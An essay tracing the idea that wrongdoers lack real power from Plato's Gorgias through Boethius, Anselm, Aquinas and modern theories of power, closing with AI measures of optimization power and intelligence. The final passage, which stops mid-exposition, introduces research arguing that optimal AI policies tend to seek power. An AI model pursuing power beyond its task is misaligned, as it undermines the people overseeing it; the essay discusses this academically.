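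Plato connects knowledge with freedom in the *Lysis* (207d-210d), where Socrates questions a boy of that name. Lysis' parents love him and want him to be happy, yet they will not let him drive his father's chariot or the mule cart, or touch his mother's loom. A slave takes him to school and tells him what to do. Lysis explains that he is not old enough. But his parents do let him read, write and tune his lyre as he likes, so Socrates suggests that understanding matters, rather than age. The Great King of Persia would not let his own heir put a pinch of anything into the soup if he thought the young man could not cook. If he thought Socrates and Lysis were expert cooks, he would let them throw in salt by the handful.

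Socrates concludes that where we have understanding, everyone will let us do what we want, and we will be free and rule over others, but where we have none, nobody will let us do even what seems good to us. He contrasts the same two expressions, doing what we want and doing what seems good to us, when he talks to Polus.

An orator could use this example in his own defense. The Great King hands over the soup to anyone who convinces him that he can cook, and Gorgias boasted that orators convince people better than experts do. But Socrates also tells Lysis that the things we understand will be ours, because we will get some good from them. An orator who fools the king may be free to salt the soup, but if he doesn't know how to cook, he won't get that good from it.

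The tyrant differs from Lysis in that nobody can stop him. The *Alcibiades I*, a dialogue of disputed authorship, deals with this case (134e-135b). Socrates asks the young Alcibiades to imagine a sick man who knows no medicine but may do whatever he likes, and who is such a tyrant that nobody dares even to reproach him. The man will probably ruin his body. Likewise, if a man with no skill as a pilot may do as he sees fit on a ship, he and everyone aboard will drown. Socrates tells Alcibiades that he needs virtue, not a tyrant's power, if he and his city are to be happy.

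The comparison explains why impunity is dangerous to an ignorant man. Other people's objections may be the only thing that keeps him from killing himself with the wrong drug. But everyone can recognize the harm when a patient dies or a ship sinks, while Polus sees no such harm to Archelaus, who is alive and on his throne.

### The lucky tyrant

A lucky man may seem not to need knowledge. A foolish tyrant who banishes a man on a whim, and so happens to escape being poisoned by him, has great power by the formula at 470a-b, which mentions only benefit.

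Socrates' premises about injustice make it doubtful that this tyrant was lucky at all, since by escaping the poisoner he gets what Socrates would wish on an enemy. Socrates tells Polus (480e-481b) that anyone who wants to harm an enemy should make sure that the enemy never goes to court. An enemy who has stolen gold should keep it and spend it, and one who deserves to die should live for ever in his wickedness or, failing that, for as long as possible.

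A tyrant might also do the right thing by luck. Suppose he banishes a man in order to take his land, and the man turns out to be a murderer whom any honest court would have banished. The city is better off, but the tyrant seems no more just for having acted out of greed. Socrates says at 506d that the proper virtue of a thing, whether a tool, a body or a soul, comes best through order and craft rather than by accident.

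A man could still be right about what is good without knowing why. In the *Meno* (97a-c) Socrates admits that someone with a true opinion about the road to Larissa will guide travellers there as well as someone who knows it. He says true opinions are useful as long as they stay, but tend to run away unless we tie them down by working out the reason. Aristides may have been such a man, since Socrates praises his justice and says nothing of his knowledge. Power is an ability, so a ruler does not have it just because he once got what is good by luck. Knowledge would let him go on getting what is good when circumstances change or a flatterer gives him a reason to do otherwise.

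### The villain with no regrets

Polus presents Archelaus as the opposite case, a clever man who gets everything he aims at and never regrets it. The historian Thucydides credits Archelaus with building forts and straight roads and equipping the Macedonian army better than the eight kings before him, so he was not someone who murdered on impulse and then broke down. He wants a throne, as many people do, whereas Caligula wants other people's suffering for its own sake.

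In Book IX of the *Republic* (577d-e), Socrates says that a soul with a tyrant inside it does least of all what it wants and is full of confusion and regret. Many scholars picture this tyrannical man as a slave to bodily pleasure, like an addict. Bates (2024), in *Plato's Treatment of Injustice in the Republic*, objects that such a person is an unlikely political tyrant and argues that the man's ruling aim is freedom from every constraint. Her description would fit Archelaus better, but Archelaus's lack of regret would remain a difficulty.

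Socrates can answer that regret is only a symptom, and that a man can be seriously ill and feel well. He says that people who dodge punishment see how painful it is but are blind to its benefits (479b). In his story of the dead, the judges examine each soul naked. They find the soul of some great king covered with scars, one for every perjury and injustice. No one could see these scars while he was alive and well dressed.

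The eternal punishment in the dialogue's closing myth would certainly make Archelaus sorry. But if punishment were the only thing wrong with his life, Polus could agree that murder is foolish when murderers are punished after death, and still envy any tyrant who had no such punishment to fear. Socrates therefore has to maintain that the scars injustice leaves on the soul are bad in themselves. If they are, knowing how to achieve his ends could not help the tyrant, since greater skill would only bring him more scars. But if injustice does not damage the soul, he has got what he wanted and has no reason to regret anything.

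### Callicles' challenge

Callicles denies that injustice damages anyone strong enough to get away with it. Renaud (2003), in *Commettre l'injustice est pire que la subir*, arranges Socrates' three opponents by what they concede. Gorgias tacitly accepts that the just is fine and that the fine is good. Polus accepts that the just is fine but not that it is good, and Callicles denies that it is either.

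Callicles thinks that Polus lost because he was ashamed to say what he thought (482c-484c). Doing injustice, he says, is more shameful than suffering it only by convention. By nature, suffering injustice is worse and therefore more shameful, and it is fit only for a slave who would be better off dead. In his view, the weak majority make the laws to protect themselves, and they call it unjust to want more than others because they are content with equality. Among animals and states, however, the stronger rule the weaker and take more, and Xerxes had no other right to invade Greece. Cities tame the strongest of the young like lion cubs, but one day a man will come who throws off this training, tramples on the laws and makes himself master.

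Callicles then describes how such a man should live (491e-492c). He should let his desires grow as large as possible, and have the courage and intelligence to satisfy them. Callicles says that most people cannot do this, so they praise temperance and justice to hide their weakness. He thinks nothing could be worse than temperance for a man who can become a tyrant.

Roberts shows that this undermines the argument against Polus. If things that are more shameful *by nature* are more painful or worse, but doing injustice is more shameful only *by convention*, nothing follows about whether doing injustice is worse. Roberts doubts that Polus had this distinction in mind, but Callicles certainly does. Socrates replies at 489a-b that the many are stronger than any one man and hold that equality is just, so by Callicles' own principle equality must be just by nature. Callicles protests that by "stronger"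 he did not mean a rabble of slaves, and Socrates has to start again.

For some sixteen pages after this, Socrates hardly mentions the comparison between doing and suffering injustice and talks about pleasure and temperance instead. Roberts explains this as an indirect reply to Callicles, who thinks that the best life is one of large appetites constantly satisfied and that injustice is good because it feeds them. If Socrates can show that this life is miserable, Callicles loses his reason for objecting to the argument against Polus.

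This explains the order of the conversation well, but it does not repair the earlier argument, because Vlastos would still have reasons to object even if Callicles no longer did. Socrates needs to explain why injustice is bad for the unjust man himself.

### Order in the soul

At 503d-508a, Socrates compares the soul to the things craftsmen make. Builders, shipwrights and painters fit their materials together in a definite order rather than at random, and a house or ship is good when it has this order and bad when it does not. Order likewise produces health in the body and, Socrates says, justice and temperance in the soul.

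Callicles soon refuses to go on, and Socrates has to answer his own questions. His argument, in outline, is:

1. Each thing is good when it has the order proper to it.
2. A soul with its proper order is temperate, so a temperate soul is good.
3. A temperate person does what is fitting towards gods and human beings, so he is pious and just. He also pursues and avoids what he should, and stands firm where he should, so he is brave.
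4. Such a person is completely good, and a good person does well in whatever he does.
5. Whoever does well is happy, and the wicked man, who does badly, is wretched.

Socrates adds that a man who lets his desires run wild lives like a robber. Such a man cannot be a friend to any human being or god, because he can share nothing with them. Socrates says that order and friendship hold heaven and earth together, and that Callicles has overlooked this because he neglects geometry.

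This argument explains why injustice is bad for the unjust man himself, since it disorders his soul as disease disorders his body. It also explains how injustice could spoil everything else a tyrant does, including repairing the harbour. If the argument succeeds, Archelaus has failed by the only standard that matters, however he feels about it.

Two of its steps are weak, however. One is the move from order to justice. A pirate ship needs to be as well built as a merchant ship, and a man may organise his whole life around keeping a stolen throne. Callicles' ideal ruler has courage and intelligence, and Archelaus evidently had considerable self-discipline. Socrates can say that this is not the order *proper* to a soul, but then he has to show that a soul's proper order includes treating other people justly. He says only that a temperate man will do what is fitting towards them. Callicles could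 have replied that it is fitting for a superior man to take what he wants from weaker people.

The other weak step is from doing well to being happy. The Greek phrase for "do well", like the English one, can mean either acting rightly or prospering. A good man does well in the first sense, but it takes a further argument to show that he also prospers, which Polus and Callicles deny.

Socrates says that arguments of iron and adamant hold his conclusion in place (508e-509a), but also that he does not know how these things are, only that everyone he has met who said otherwise ended up looking ridiculous. The weaker conclusion of 468e, that a man can do as he sees fit without doing what he wants, does not depend on the premise that injustice harms the unjust, but the claim that tyrants as a class have the least power depends on it almost entirely. Without it, Socrates can say only that tyrants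 sometimes make mistakes, and Archelaus does not seem to have made many.

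## Boethius, Anselm and Aquinas on the power to do wrong

About nine hundred years after Plato, the Roman statesman and philosopher Boethius argued that all wicked people, tyrants or not, are weak because of the nature of wickedness.

Boethius wrote *The Consolation of Philosophy* around 524, while in prison awaiting execution. In the book he complains to Philosophy, who visits him in the form of a woman, that wickedness flourishes and virtue is trampled although a good and all-powerful God governs the world. She answers that good people are always powerful and wicked people always weak.

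### Why the wicked fail

Her main argument, in Book IV, runs:

1. Whatever people do depends on will and power. Without the will a man does not try, and without the power he tries in vain.
2. So a man who gets what he wills has the power to get it, and a man who does not get it lacks that power.
3. Everyone, good or bad, wills to be happy, and happiness is the good.
4. People become good by attaining the good.
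5. So good people get what they will.
6. Bad people do not, because if they attained the good they would no longer be bad.
7. So the good are powerful and the wicked are weak.

The first three steps largely follow the *Gorgias*. Boethius adds the claim that people become good by attaining the good. He does not need the separate argument that Socrates needed to show that injustice is bad for the unjust man, because on his account anyone who had attained the good would not be wicked.

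This makes the argument much shorter, but it uses "good" both for the happiness that everyone seeks and for the virtue that only some people have. Boethius thinks this is justified because Philosophy argued earlier in the book that God is both happiness and the good itself, so nobody can be happy without becoming like God. Anyone who accepts this argument can conclude that Archelaus was unhappy just from the fact that he was wicked. Polus would not accept this argument, since he thinks Archelaus is both unjust and happy.

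The argument also depends on failure being proof of inability, but good archers sometimes miss. Wicked people occasionally reform, so some of them presumably had the power to attain the good before they used it.

### Walking on one's hands

Philosophy supports her conclusion with an example that is not in Plato. Walking is natural to human beings and is the natural function of the feet. One man walks on his feet, while another, who lacks the natural use of his feet, tries to walk on his hands. Boethius has no doubt that the first man is more capable. Philosophy says that virtue is likewise the natural means of reaching the good. The wicked seek the same good, but through greed and desire, which are not suited to reaching it. She adds that the most capable walker would be one who could go on until no path was left, and that good people have similarly reached the end of everything there is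 to seek.

The example works because the man on his hands is trying to walk and has no better way to do it. An acrobat with healthy feet might walk on his hands to win a bet, and he can do something most people cannot. Whether a tyrant is more like the lame man or the acrobat depends on what the tyrant is trying to do.

Philosophy believes that nature draws everyone towards the good, so even the wicked are trying to reach it. She asks why they abandon virtue. If they do not know what is good, they are ignorant, and nothing is weaker than the blindness of ignorance. If they know but their passions lead them astray, they are weak in self-control. If they turn away from the good altogether, they abandon the common end of all things and, she says, lose their existence along with their power. Just as a corpse is a dead man but not strictly a man, the wicked are wicked but do not exist in the full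 sense.

She admits that this is a strange thing to say about most of mankind. The claim also does little to show that tyrants are weak in a sense that would interest Polus, since a man who no longer exists in the full sense can still order an execution.

### Whether evil is nothing

Philosophy prepares another argument at the end of Book III. She reasons that nothing is beyond the power of an all-powerful God, but God cannot do evil, so evil must be nothing. Boethius asks whether she is playing with him and weaving a labyrinth he cannot escape. In Book IV she uses her conclusion to argue that the wicked can do nothing, since they can do only evil.

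None of this is in Socrates' argument with Polus, where disease and poverty count as bad things and nobody doubts that they exist. A robber plainly does something when he takes someone's purse. Boethius may mean that evil is only a lack of good, as blindness is a lack of sight. Even then, a king who blinds his prisoners does something to them.

Philosophy also compares human beings with God, who can do everything but cannot do evil. Human beings can do evil, yet they can do less than God because they cannot do everything. This comparison does not show that the ability to do evil is worthless or unreal. A millionaire without a bicycle is richer than a clerk who has one, but the bicycle is still one of the clerk's possessions.

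Philosophy's last argument is the closest to Plato. She argues that all power is desirable, and that things are desirable because of their relation to the good. The power to commit crimes has no relation to the good, so it is not power. Socrates had argued in much the same way from Polus' admission that power is good for its possessor. Philosophy then credits Plato with the view that only the wise can do what they desire, while the wicked do what they like, though in the *Gorgias* Socrates had spoken only of orators and tyrants.

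Philosophy does not deny that bad people are capable of evil, but she says this capability comes from weakness. *Commentary Cons. Phil. Book 4 Prosa 2*, a set of notes on the Latin text, points out that she calls it *possibilitas*, formed from the verb "to be able", which does not mean the same as *potentia* or *potestas*, the usual words for power. It reads her as deliberately ironic. But the word is also a concession, because it gives Boethius a name for what a tyrant can do that a good man can't bring himself to do.

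### Anselm on weakness and freedom

Anselm, an eleventh-century monk who became archbishop of Canterbury, asked how God can be omnipotent if he cannot decay, lie, or make what has happened not have happened. In *How he is omnipotent*, a chapter of his *Proslogion*, Anselm answers that being capable of such things is weakness. Anyone who can do them can do what is not for his own good and what he ought not to do. The more he can do this, the more power adversity and perversity have over him, and the less he has over them.

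Anselm explains that people often use words for doing and being able where they do not strictly apply. We say "This man sits just as that man does", although sitting is not doing anything. Elsewhere he mentions that we call a weak man "able" to be beaten by a strong one, when the ability really belongs to the strong man.

This is a good account of decay and defeat, which happen to people. It is less convincing for lying, which is something the liar does. Nor is it clear why being able to undo the past would harm anyone. Thomas Aquinas later gave a better reason why God cannot undo the past, which is that it would be a contradiction for Socrates both to have sat and not to have sat.

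Anselm applies a similar idea to freedom in *On Free Will*, a conversation between a teacher and a student. The student has heard that free will is the ability to sin or not to sin. The teacher objects that God and the good angels cannot sin, so by this definition they would have no free will. He then asks which will is freer, one that can never turn away from what is right or one that can. The student replies that he does not see why a will that can both sin and not sin is not the freer one.

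The teacher asks the student to compare two people who are as they ought to be and as it is good for them to be, only one of whom can lose this condition. The student agrees that the one who cannot lose it is freer, and that sin is always shameful and harmful. The teacher concludes that the ability to sin makes a will less free, and so is neither freedom nor part of it.

The student gives in too soon. A drinker who gets a friend to lock up his wine may be much better off, and in one sense more his own master, but he has still lost the freedom to drink it. The teacher has shown that if sin is always harmful, the ability to sin is not worth having. To show that this ability is not freedom, he needs a definition of freedom.

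Anselm defines freedom of will as the ability to keep one's will right for the sake of its being right, where a right will is one that wills what it ought. Before giving this definition, he asks his student whether the first human beings and angels had free will in order to get what they wanted, or in order to will what they ought and what was good for them, and the student chooses the latter. This departs greatly from Plato and Boethius, who judge a man's power by whether he gets what he himself wants. Because Anselm judges a will by what it is for, he does not have to show that a sinner really wanted something else.

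Anselm insists that sinners want to sin. A man who lies to save his life wills the lie for the sake of his life, just as people will to drink absinthe for the sake of their health. Socrates had used unpleasant medicine to suggest the opposite to Polus, that people who drink it want the health and not the drink. The teacher in Anselm's dialogue grants that the man lies unwillingly in a sense, but says that he still lies willingly, because nobody can will against his will. Temptation has no power to overcome a right will. When such a will gives way, "it is not conquered by another power but by itself."

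This is hard to reconcile with the *Proslogion*, where Anselm treats the ability to lie as a power that something else has over the liar. If the will conquers itself, the power seems to belong to the will. Anselm even says that Satan and the first man sinned through a power of sinning, and denies only that this power belonged to their freedom.

*On Free Will* also gives a reason to doubt Boethius' inference that wicked people lack power because they fail to attain the good. A man with good eyes cannot see a mountain in the dark, but he has not lost the power of sight. Anselm thinks that people who have lost their right will similarly still have the power to keep one, although they cannot get it back without God's help. If he is right, wicked people can fail to attain the good and still have a power that would keep them good if they had a right will again.

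### Aquinas on falling short

Thomas Aquinas, a thirteenth-century Dominican theologian, faced the same puzzle as Anselm. In *God's Power*, a question in his *Summa Theologiae*, he considers the objection that sinning is doing something, God cannot sin, and so God is not omnipotent. Aquinas replies that to sin is to fall short of a perfect action, so being able to sin is being able to act defectively, which an omnipotent being cannot do.

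Aquinas's reply depends on a distinction between active power, the power to act on something else, and passive power, the capacity to be acted on. Things have active power to the extent that they are complete, and passive power to the extent that they are deficient. God has only active power. Aquinas gives the example that the hotter a thing is, the more power it has to heat other things. A stove that sometimes fails to warm the room does not have an extra power that a better stove lacks.

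A beginner at the piano can hit wrong notes, but nobody would list this among his abilities. A concert pianist, however, can hit a wrong note on purpose to make an audience laugh, which takes skill. Socrates himself argued in the *Hippias Minor* that an expert in arithmetic has the most power to give wrong answers. A deliberate wrong note is not a failed attempt to play the right one. If a deliberate sin is still a lapse, the sinner must fall short either of something he was trying to do or of a standard that applies to him whatever he was trying to do.

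Aquinas also has to deal with Aristotle's remark that God can do bad things. He suggests three readings. Aristotle might have meant things that seem evil now but would be good if God did them. He might have been following the popular belief that some men, such as Jupiter, had become gods. Or he might have meant that God could do evil if he willed to. Aquinas accepts this last claim as true even though God cannot will evil, just as "If a man is a donkey, he has four feet" is true even though a man cannot be a donkey.

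### Pike's objection

In 1969 the American philosopher Nelson Pike argued that God cannot be both omnipotent and unable to sin. *Maximal Power* (Flint and Freddoso 1983) summarises his reasoning. An omnipotent being can bring about any state of affairs that we can describe without contradiction. Anyone who brought about certain of these states would deserve moral blame. So an omnipotent being can do something blameworthy. Pike concluded that believers should stop saying that God is unable to sin.

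Boethius started from the same two beliefs and inferred that evil must be nothing. Pike's formulation makes that inference very hard to accept. "Sin" may name a defect, but "a child is being tortured" describes something that happens. If one being can bring it about and another cannot, the second lacks an ability that the first has. It is still an ability even if we call it a weakness and are glad that somebody lacks it.

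The British philosopher Peter Geach gave up omnipotence instead. He thought it was enough for God to be "almighty", meaning that he has power over all things and nobody can thwart him. Flint and Freddoso wanted to keep both beliefs, partly by widening what it means to bring something about. A mother who offers her son only Rice Krispies and the Raisin Bran he hates has, in a sense, brought it about that he freely chooses Rice Krispies. They point out that we judge people's power largely by this kind of influence. Gorgias would have agreed, since an orator who wants an enemy dead persuades a jury to vote for his death. God could similarly bring about a child's torture by creating a person who he knows will freely commit it, and he might be justified in doing so if the world as a whole were better for containing such free people.

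Morriston (2001), in *Omnipotence and necessary moral perfection*, replies by comparing a man who can bake a cake with one who can only ask him to bake it. Both can see to it that there is a cake, but the baker has more power where cakes are concerned. In the same way, if human beings can torture a child themselves and God can only allow it, they have a power that he lacks.

Some evils are so bad that God could not allow them, such as the torture of innocent people for ever. Flint and Freddoso hold that such evils are not really possible, because God necessarily exists and would never permit them. Nobody lacks a power by being unable to do the impossible. Morriston (2001) objects in *Omnipotence and the Anselmian God* that this defence would excuse almost any inability. He imagines a necessarily existing person called Sally, whose nature makes her prevent heavy rocks from floating in the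 air. Floating rocks would then be impossible, so her inability to make a rock float would not count against her being omnipotent, which is absurd.

He thinks philosophers who argue this way have confused how much power the best possible God would have with how much power omnipotence requires. They may have invented an interesting new concept, but they are no longer discussing omnipotence. Socrates' critics made a similar objection to his argument with Polus, that how much power a tyrant has is a separate question from how much of it is worth having.

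Garcia, also writing about the replies to Pike's objection, thinks the arguments that omnipotence and essential goodness are compatible largely succeed.

### What the wrongdoer is trying to do

The reply that Morriston finds most attractive compares two men who cannot hurt their neighbours, one because he is paralysed and the other because he could never bring himself to do it. The second man still has the power to hurt his neighbour. Perhaps God likewise has the power to do evil but cannot bring himself to use it, which is close to what Aquinas said about the donkey.

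Morriston replies that an omnipotent being needs the power to choose as well as to carry out its choices. A being that could do anything if only it could make up its mind would be pitifully weak. He imagines a demon as strong as God who can choose only what is evil or necessary for some further evil. The demon can easily torture children, but he cannot bring himself to make a sunset for its own sake. Morriston says that the demon is not omnipotent, because he lacks a kind of self-control, and asks why we should judge God differently if God cannot choose evil.

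He allows that Plato and Aquinas have an answer. If people always choose what they think good, then anyone who chooses evil fails to get what he really wants, and being able to fail in this way is a disadvantage. On this view the demon never gets what he most deeply wants, whereas God always does and so loses nothing by being unable to choose evil.

The answer requires us to describe a wrong act as a failed attempt at something else. Archelaus wanted his young half-brother dead, and he killed him. Boethius has to say that Archelaus was also trying to be happy, and failed at that. Anselm can say that the purpose of Archelaus's will was to keep to what is right, and that he did not keep to it. Aquinas can say that the murder fell short of what a human action should be. But Archelaus failed at something he was trying to do only if he was himself aiming at the good, as Boethius supposes. Otherwise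 he fell short of a standard that he may not have cared about.

Even if the killer was aiming at the good, he still killed the boy. A burglar who steals to be happy but stays miserable can still open locks. His misery shows that he lacks the power to make himself happy by stealing, but it doesn't show that he lacks the power to steal.

Morriston adds that many philosophers who now defend Anselm's idea of God cannot use the answer he offers on behalf of Plato and Aquinas. They believe that people are free to choose what they know to be evil, and they use this freedom to explain why God permits so much evil, so they can hardly deny that choosing evil is a real power. The man in Anselm's dialogue who lies to save his life may believe, as Anselm does, that he will lose eternal life for it. If he lies anyway, he makes a terrible choice, but he gets the few extra years he lied for.

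## Power and optimization power defined without reference to the good

Most modern definitions measure power by what a person can bring about, whether or not it benefits him. A burglar who can open locks but can't make himself happy has power under these definitions. They keep roughly what Polus meant by power but drop his assumption that power is good for whoever has it, so they avoid the contradiction Socrates found in his position.

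### Hobbes, Russell and Goldman

In Part I of *Leviathan* (1651), Hobbes defines a man's power as "his present means, to obtain some future apparent Good". The word "apparent" separates this definition from Socrates' view. The throne of Macedon seemed good to Archelaus, so by Hobbes's definition his means of getting it were power, even if the throne ruined him. Hobbes lists strength, prudence and eloquence among the natural powers. Riches, reputation and friends are instrumental powers, which people use to acquire more. Power therefore tends to grow, and Hobbes compares it to a heavy body that moves faster the further it goes.

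In *Power* (1938), the British philosopher Bertrand Russell defined power as "the production of intended effects". He would agree with Socrates about the shipwrecked merchant, who intended to get rich and did not. But Archelaus intended to take the throne and did. On Russell's definition, that success still counts as power even if Archelaus also intended to be better off and failed.

Russell wanted power to be a quantity, but he saw that this is only partly possible. If two men have similar desires, and one gets everything the other gets and more, he has more power. But if two artists both want to paint good pictures and become rich, and one succeeds only at painting and the other only at getting rich, Russell says there is no way to tell which has more power. Someone who knew how much good pictures and money were really worth could at least say which artist had gained more, but Russell does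 not appeal to such knowledge. He says only that, roughly, a man who achieves many intended effects has more power than a man who achieves few.

In *Toward a theory of social power*, the American philosopher Alvin Goldman (1972) explained power as getting what one wants. Socrates and Polus could both accept that formula. It leaves out the good only if "want" has its everyday meaning, which is how Polus and modern readers take it. The formula then describes bare power, and Archelaus had plenty of that. If people want only their real good, it describes Socratic power.

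### Power and luck

People also get what they want without trying. If Perdiccas' young son had lived, he would have inherited the throne without trying, whereas Archelaus had to kill three people for it. The political philosopher Brian Barry built this difference into his definition of power. *Power and Luck* (Lukes and Haglund 2005) sets out and criticises that definition. For Barry, luck is the probability of getting what you want without trying, and decisiveness is how much that probability rises if you do try. He holds that people have more power the more opposition they could overcome.

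On this account, a man whose interests match those of powerful friends is luckier than other people but no more powerful. Socrates credited the tyrant's friend with great power, but Barry would attribute much of the friend's success to luck, since it depends on what the tyrant happens to prefer. Keith Dowding developed the idea by asking how likely a person would be to get what he wants, if he acted, in situations that differ from the actual one only in other people's preferences. If the tyrant came to dislike his friend, the friend would get very little of what he wants.

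Dowding also says that capitalists are often "systematically lucky", because elected governments have their own reasons for protecting business. Lukes and Haglund object that capitalists constrain governments simply by carrying on their business, and that calling this luck takes inequality out of politics. They conclude that every conception of power depends on some moral and political viewpoint. This may be true of how people decide which kinds of influence to call power, but it does not make power depend on the good, as Socrates wanted, because Barry and Dowding can both measure a man's power without asking whether what he wants is worth having.

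### The interests of those subject to power

In *Power: A Radical View* (2005, first published in 1974), the sociologist Steven Lukes does define power by reference to the good, but he means the good of the people subject to it. He says that A exercises power over B when A affects B in a way that is contrary to B's interests, even if B doesn't know what those interests are. Lukes thinks that the most effective power shapes people's desires so that they accept their place and have no grievances. He therefore counts their *real* interests, which he identifies with what they would want if they could choose for themselves.

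Suppose an orator persuades an assembly of farmers to vote for a war that will ruin them. They cheer him and feel no conflict with him, but on Lukes' definition he has exercised power over them. Gorgias' success with his brother's patients is a harder case, because the surgery he talked them into was good for them. Lukes suggests that when A overrides B's preferences in B's real interests, A has at most a short-term power, which ends when B recognises those interests. He sees that tyrants could abuse this idea, so he requires that B identify his own interests, in conditions where he is reasonably independent of A.

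Lukes' "real interests" resemble the hidden wants that some scholars find in the *Gorgias*, but Lukes reaches the opposite conclusion about tyrants. Socrates says that injustice makes a tyrant weak because it harms him. For Lukes, a ruler who harms his subjects exercises power over them, whether or not he also harms himself.

Lukes and Socrates also treat ignorance differently. For Lukes, ignorance removes power only when nobody could have discovered the truth. A company that unknowingly sells a dangerous drug still exercises power over the public if its scientists could have discovered the danger. Cigarette companies, on his view, did not exercise this kind of power before anyone suspected that smoking was harmful. Socrates denies that tyrants have power even though they might learn what is good if someone questioned them.

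Lukes also discusses a modern claim that sounds much like Socrates'. The political theorist Hannah Arendt defined power as the human ability to act in concert, so that it belongs to groups and lasts only while they stay together. This allowed her to call tyranny "the most violent and least powerful of forms of government", an observation she credits to Montesquieu. Lukes calls definitions like hers persuasive redefinitions. He argues that she could say everything she wants to about cooperation more clearly while still counting coercion as power.

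The same complaint applies to Socrates, who could have told Polus that tyrants are mistaken and wretched without denying that they are powerful. In his defence, he was arguing from Polus' own admission that power is good for its possessor. Lukes makes no such admission, so Socrates' argument does not require him to retract anything.

### Optimization power in bits

Researchers in artificial intelligence have tried to define power for agents that might have any goal at all. An agent, in this sense, is anything that chooses actions in order to reach a goal. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed one of the simplest definitions in *Measuring Optimization Power*, a blog post from October 2008. To apply it, one ranks all the possible outcomes by the agent's preferences, finds the outcome that actually came about, and works out what share of all the outcomes rank at least as high. The smaller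 the share, the smaller the target the agent hit. Because these shares can be tiny, Yudkowsky takes a logarithm:

optimization power = −log₂ (outcomes ranked at least as high ÷ all outcomes)

The result is in bits, and each extra bit means the agent hit a target half the size. Suppose there are 1,024 equally likely outcomes and the agent prefers one to the other in any pair.

| Place of the outcome in the agent's ranking | Share ranked at least as high | Optimization power |
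|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1/1,024 | 10 bits |
| 2nd | 2/1,024 | 9 bits |
| 32nd | 32/1,024 | 5 bits |
| 512th | 512/1,024 | 1 bit |
| 1,024th | 1,024/1,024 | 0 bits |

An outcome drawn at random from the 1,024 places scores about 1.44 bits on average. The average is above zero because the worst outcome scores 0 and every other outcome scores more. About half of random draws score less than 1 bit, and one in 1,024 scores the full 10.

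A single high score could therefore be luck. Yudkowsky treats it as evidence that something was aiming at the outcome, since it measures how surprising the outcome would be otherwise. A reader replied that we must also consider how likely the outcome would be if an agent had been at work. If any agent would have achieved at least 100 bits, then a 10-bit outcome is evidence that *no* agent was at work, even though chance produces such a good outcome only once in 1,024 tries. Yudkowsky also suggests measuring plans instead of outcomes, by asking how few of the possible plans have an expected result as good as the agent's. This comes closer to measuring an ability, because a foolish plan that happens to turn out well does not get a high score.

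The measure also assumes that all outcomes are equally likely. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023), a review of this measure and its rivals, starts from a default distribution, which describes what would probably happen if the agent did nothing or took some standard action. The default matters for the same reason that luck mattered to Barry. If a prince already has an even chance of inheriting the throne, and that is the outcome he wants most, getting it shows only 1 bit of optimization power, however large the kingdom.

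The measure also needs a ranking of outcomes, and the same outcome scores differently on different rankings. Suppose there were 1,024 equally likely ways for the Macedonian succession to turn out, and Archelaus got the one he ranked first. That outcome scores 10 bits on his ranking. If the mother of the boy in the well ranked the outcomes in exactly the reverse order, it scores 0 bits on hers. Both figures are correct, so the question of how much optimization power Archelaus had is incomplete until someone says whose ranking to use. In practice, people use the agent's own.

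Yudkowsky gives the example of a switch that will either save the world or destroy it. If both settings are equally likely at the start, someone who sets the switch to the outcome they want has exerted 1 bit of optimization power, whether they want to save the world or destroy it.

Another reader asked what distinguishes this quantity from wealth and power, which also let people achieve unlikely goals. Yudkowsky answered that he defined intelligence as efficient optimization across many domains, not as a number of bits in just one. The bits alone come close to what Polus admired, since a rich fool scores as highly as a clever man with no resources if both get their way.

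### Intelligence as success at many goals

A year earlier, in *Universal Intelligence*, Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter (2007) had proposed a measure that does not depend on any one agent's preferences. They condensed psychologists' definitions of intelligence into the statement that it "measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They noted that these definitions leave the goal unspecified.

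To turn this into mathematics, they imagine an agent exchanging signals with an environment. The agent sends actions, and the environment sends back observations and a numerical reward. In one of their examples, the agent guesses how many heads will come up when two coins land, and wins a dollar if it is right. With fair coins it should always guess one. The agent's aim is always to collect as much reward as possible, and the environment determines what earns it. The agent's universal intelligence is a weighted total over all environments:

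Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent and μ is an environment. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in μ, which Legg and Hutter limit to 1. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment, and each additional bit halves the environment's weight. The sum covers every environment a computer could in principle simulate. A chess computer scores very low, because chess is only one environment among infinitely many and the machine is useless in the others. Nobody can calculate the score exactly, because no general method exists for finding the shortest program.

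Legg and Hutter separate intelligence from success in a single case, much as Socrates separated it from luck. A stranger lays out twenty ten-dollar notes and asks "Yes or no?" about each one. A player who says yes wins the note. By the thirteenth note, an intelligent player is saying yes every time, but on that note the stranger shoots anyone who says yes. A very dim player who has not noticed the pattern might say no and survive, but Legg and Hutter still count "yes" as the intelligent answer.

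Socrates thought that an intelligent person would know what is good, but to count as intelligent, Legg and Hutter's agent needs only to discover what earns reward. If one environment rewards the agent for curing patients and another rewards it for poisoning them, and the two are equally simple to describe, its performance in each counts equally towards its intelligence.

*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes Legg and Hutter's attempt to connect intelligence with good decisions in many environments, but rejects their use of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring simpler hypotheses, to justify the weights they give those environments. Without that justification, someone has to choose the weights as well as the rewards.

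*Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) studies AIXI, the theoretical agent with the highest possible universal intelligence. It replaces AIXI's stream of rewards with a utility function, which assigns a value to each whole history of the agent's actions and observations. Many utility functions are allowed, but the function must be continuous in a certain mathematical sense to ensure that a best policy exists. Suppose an agent is rewarded only for its first press of a button, and pressing at step *t* earns 1 − 1/*t*. Waiting one more step always earns slightly more, but never pressing earns nothing, so there is no best policy. Continuity rules out cases like this but still allows cruel utility functions.

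*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report whose authors include Legg and Hutter, still uses the measure as a theoretical guide to what "superintelligence" would mean. The report does not apply it literally and mentions that it could be limited to tasks of current or future human interest. This would bring the score closer to what people care about, but people take an interest in bad things as well as good ones, as Polus did in banishing people.

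### Power as access to many possible goals

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, defined power itself, which they write as POWER. They start from the view that power is the ability to achieve a range of goals. Money is power because it helps with many goals, and a man in chains has little power because he can pursue hardly any.

In their model, the world consists of a set of states, and an agent moves between them by its actions. A reward function gives each state a score and so represents a possible goal. For each reward function, one works out how much reward the agent could collect from its present state if it acted as well as possible. One then averages the results over many reward functions:

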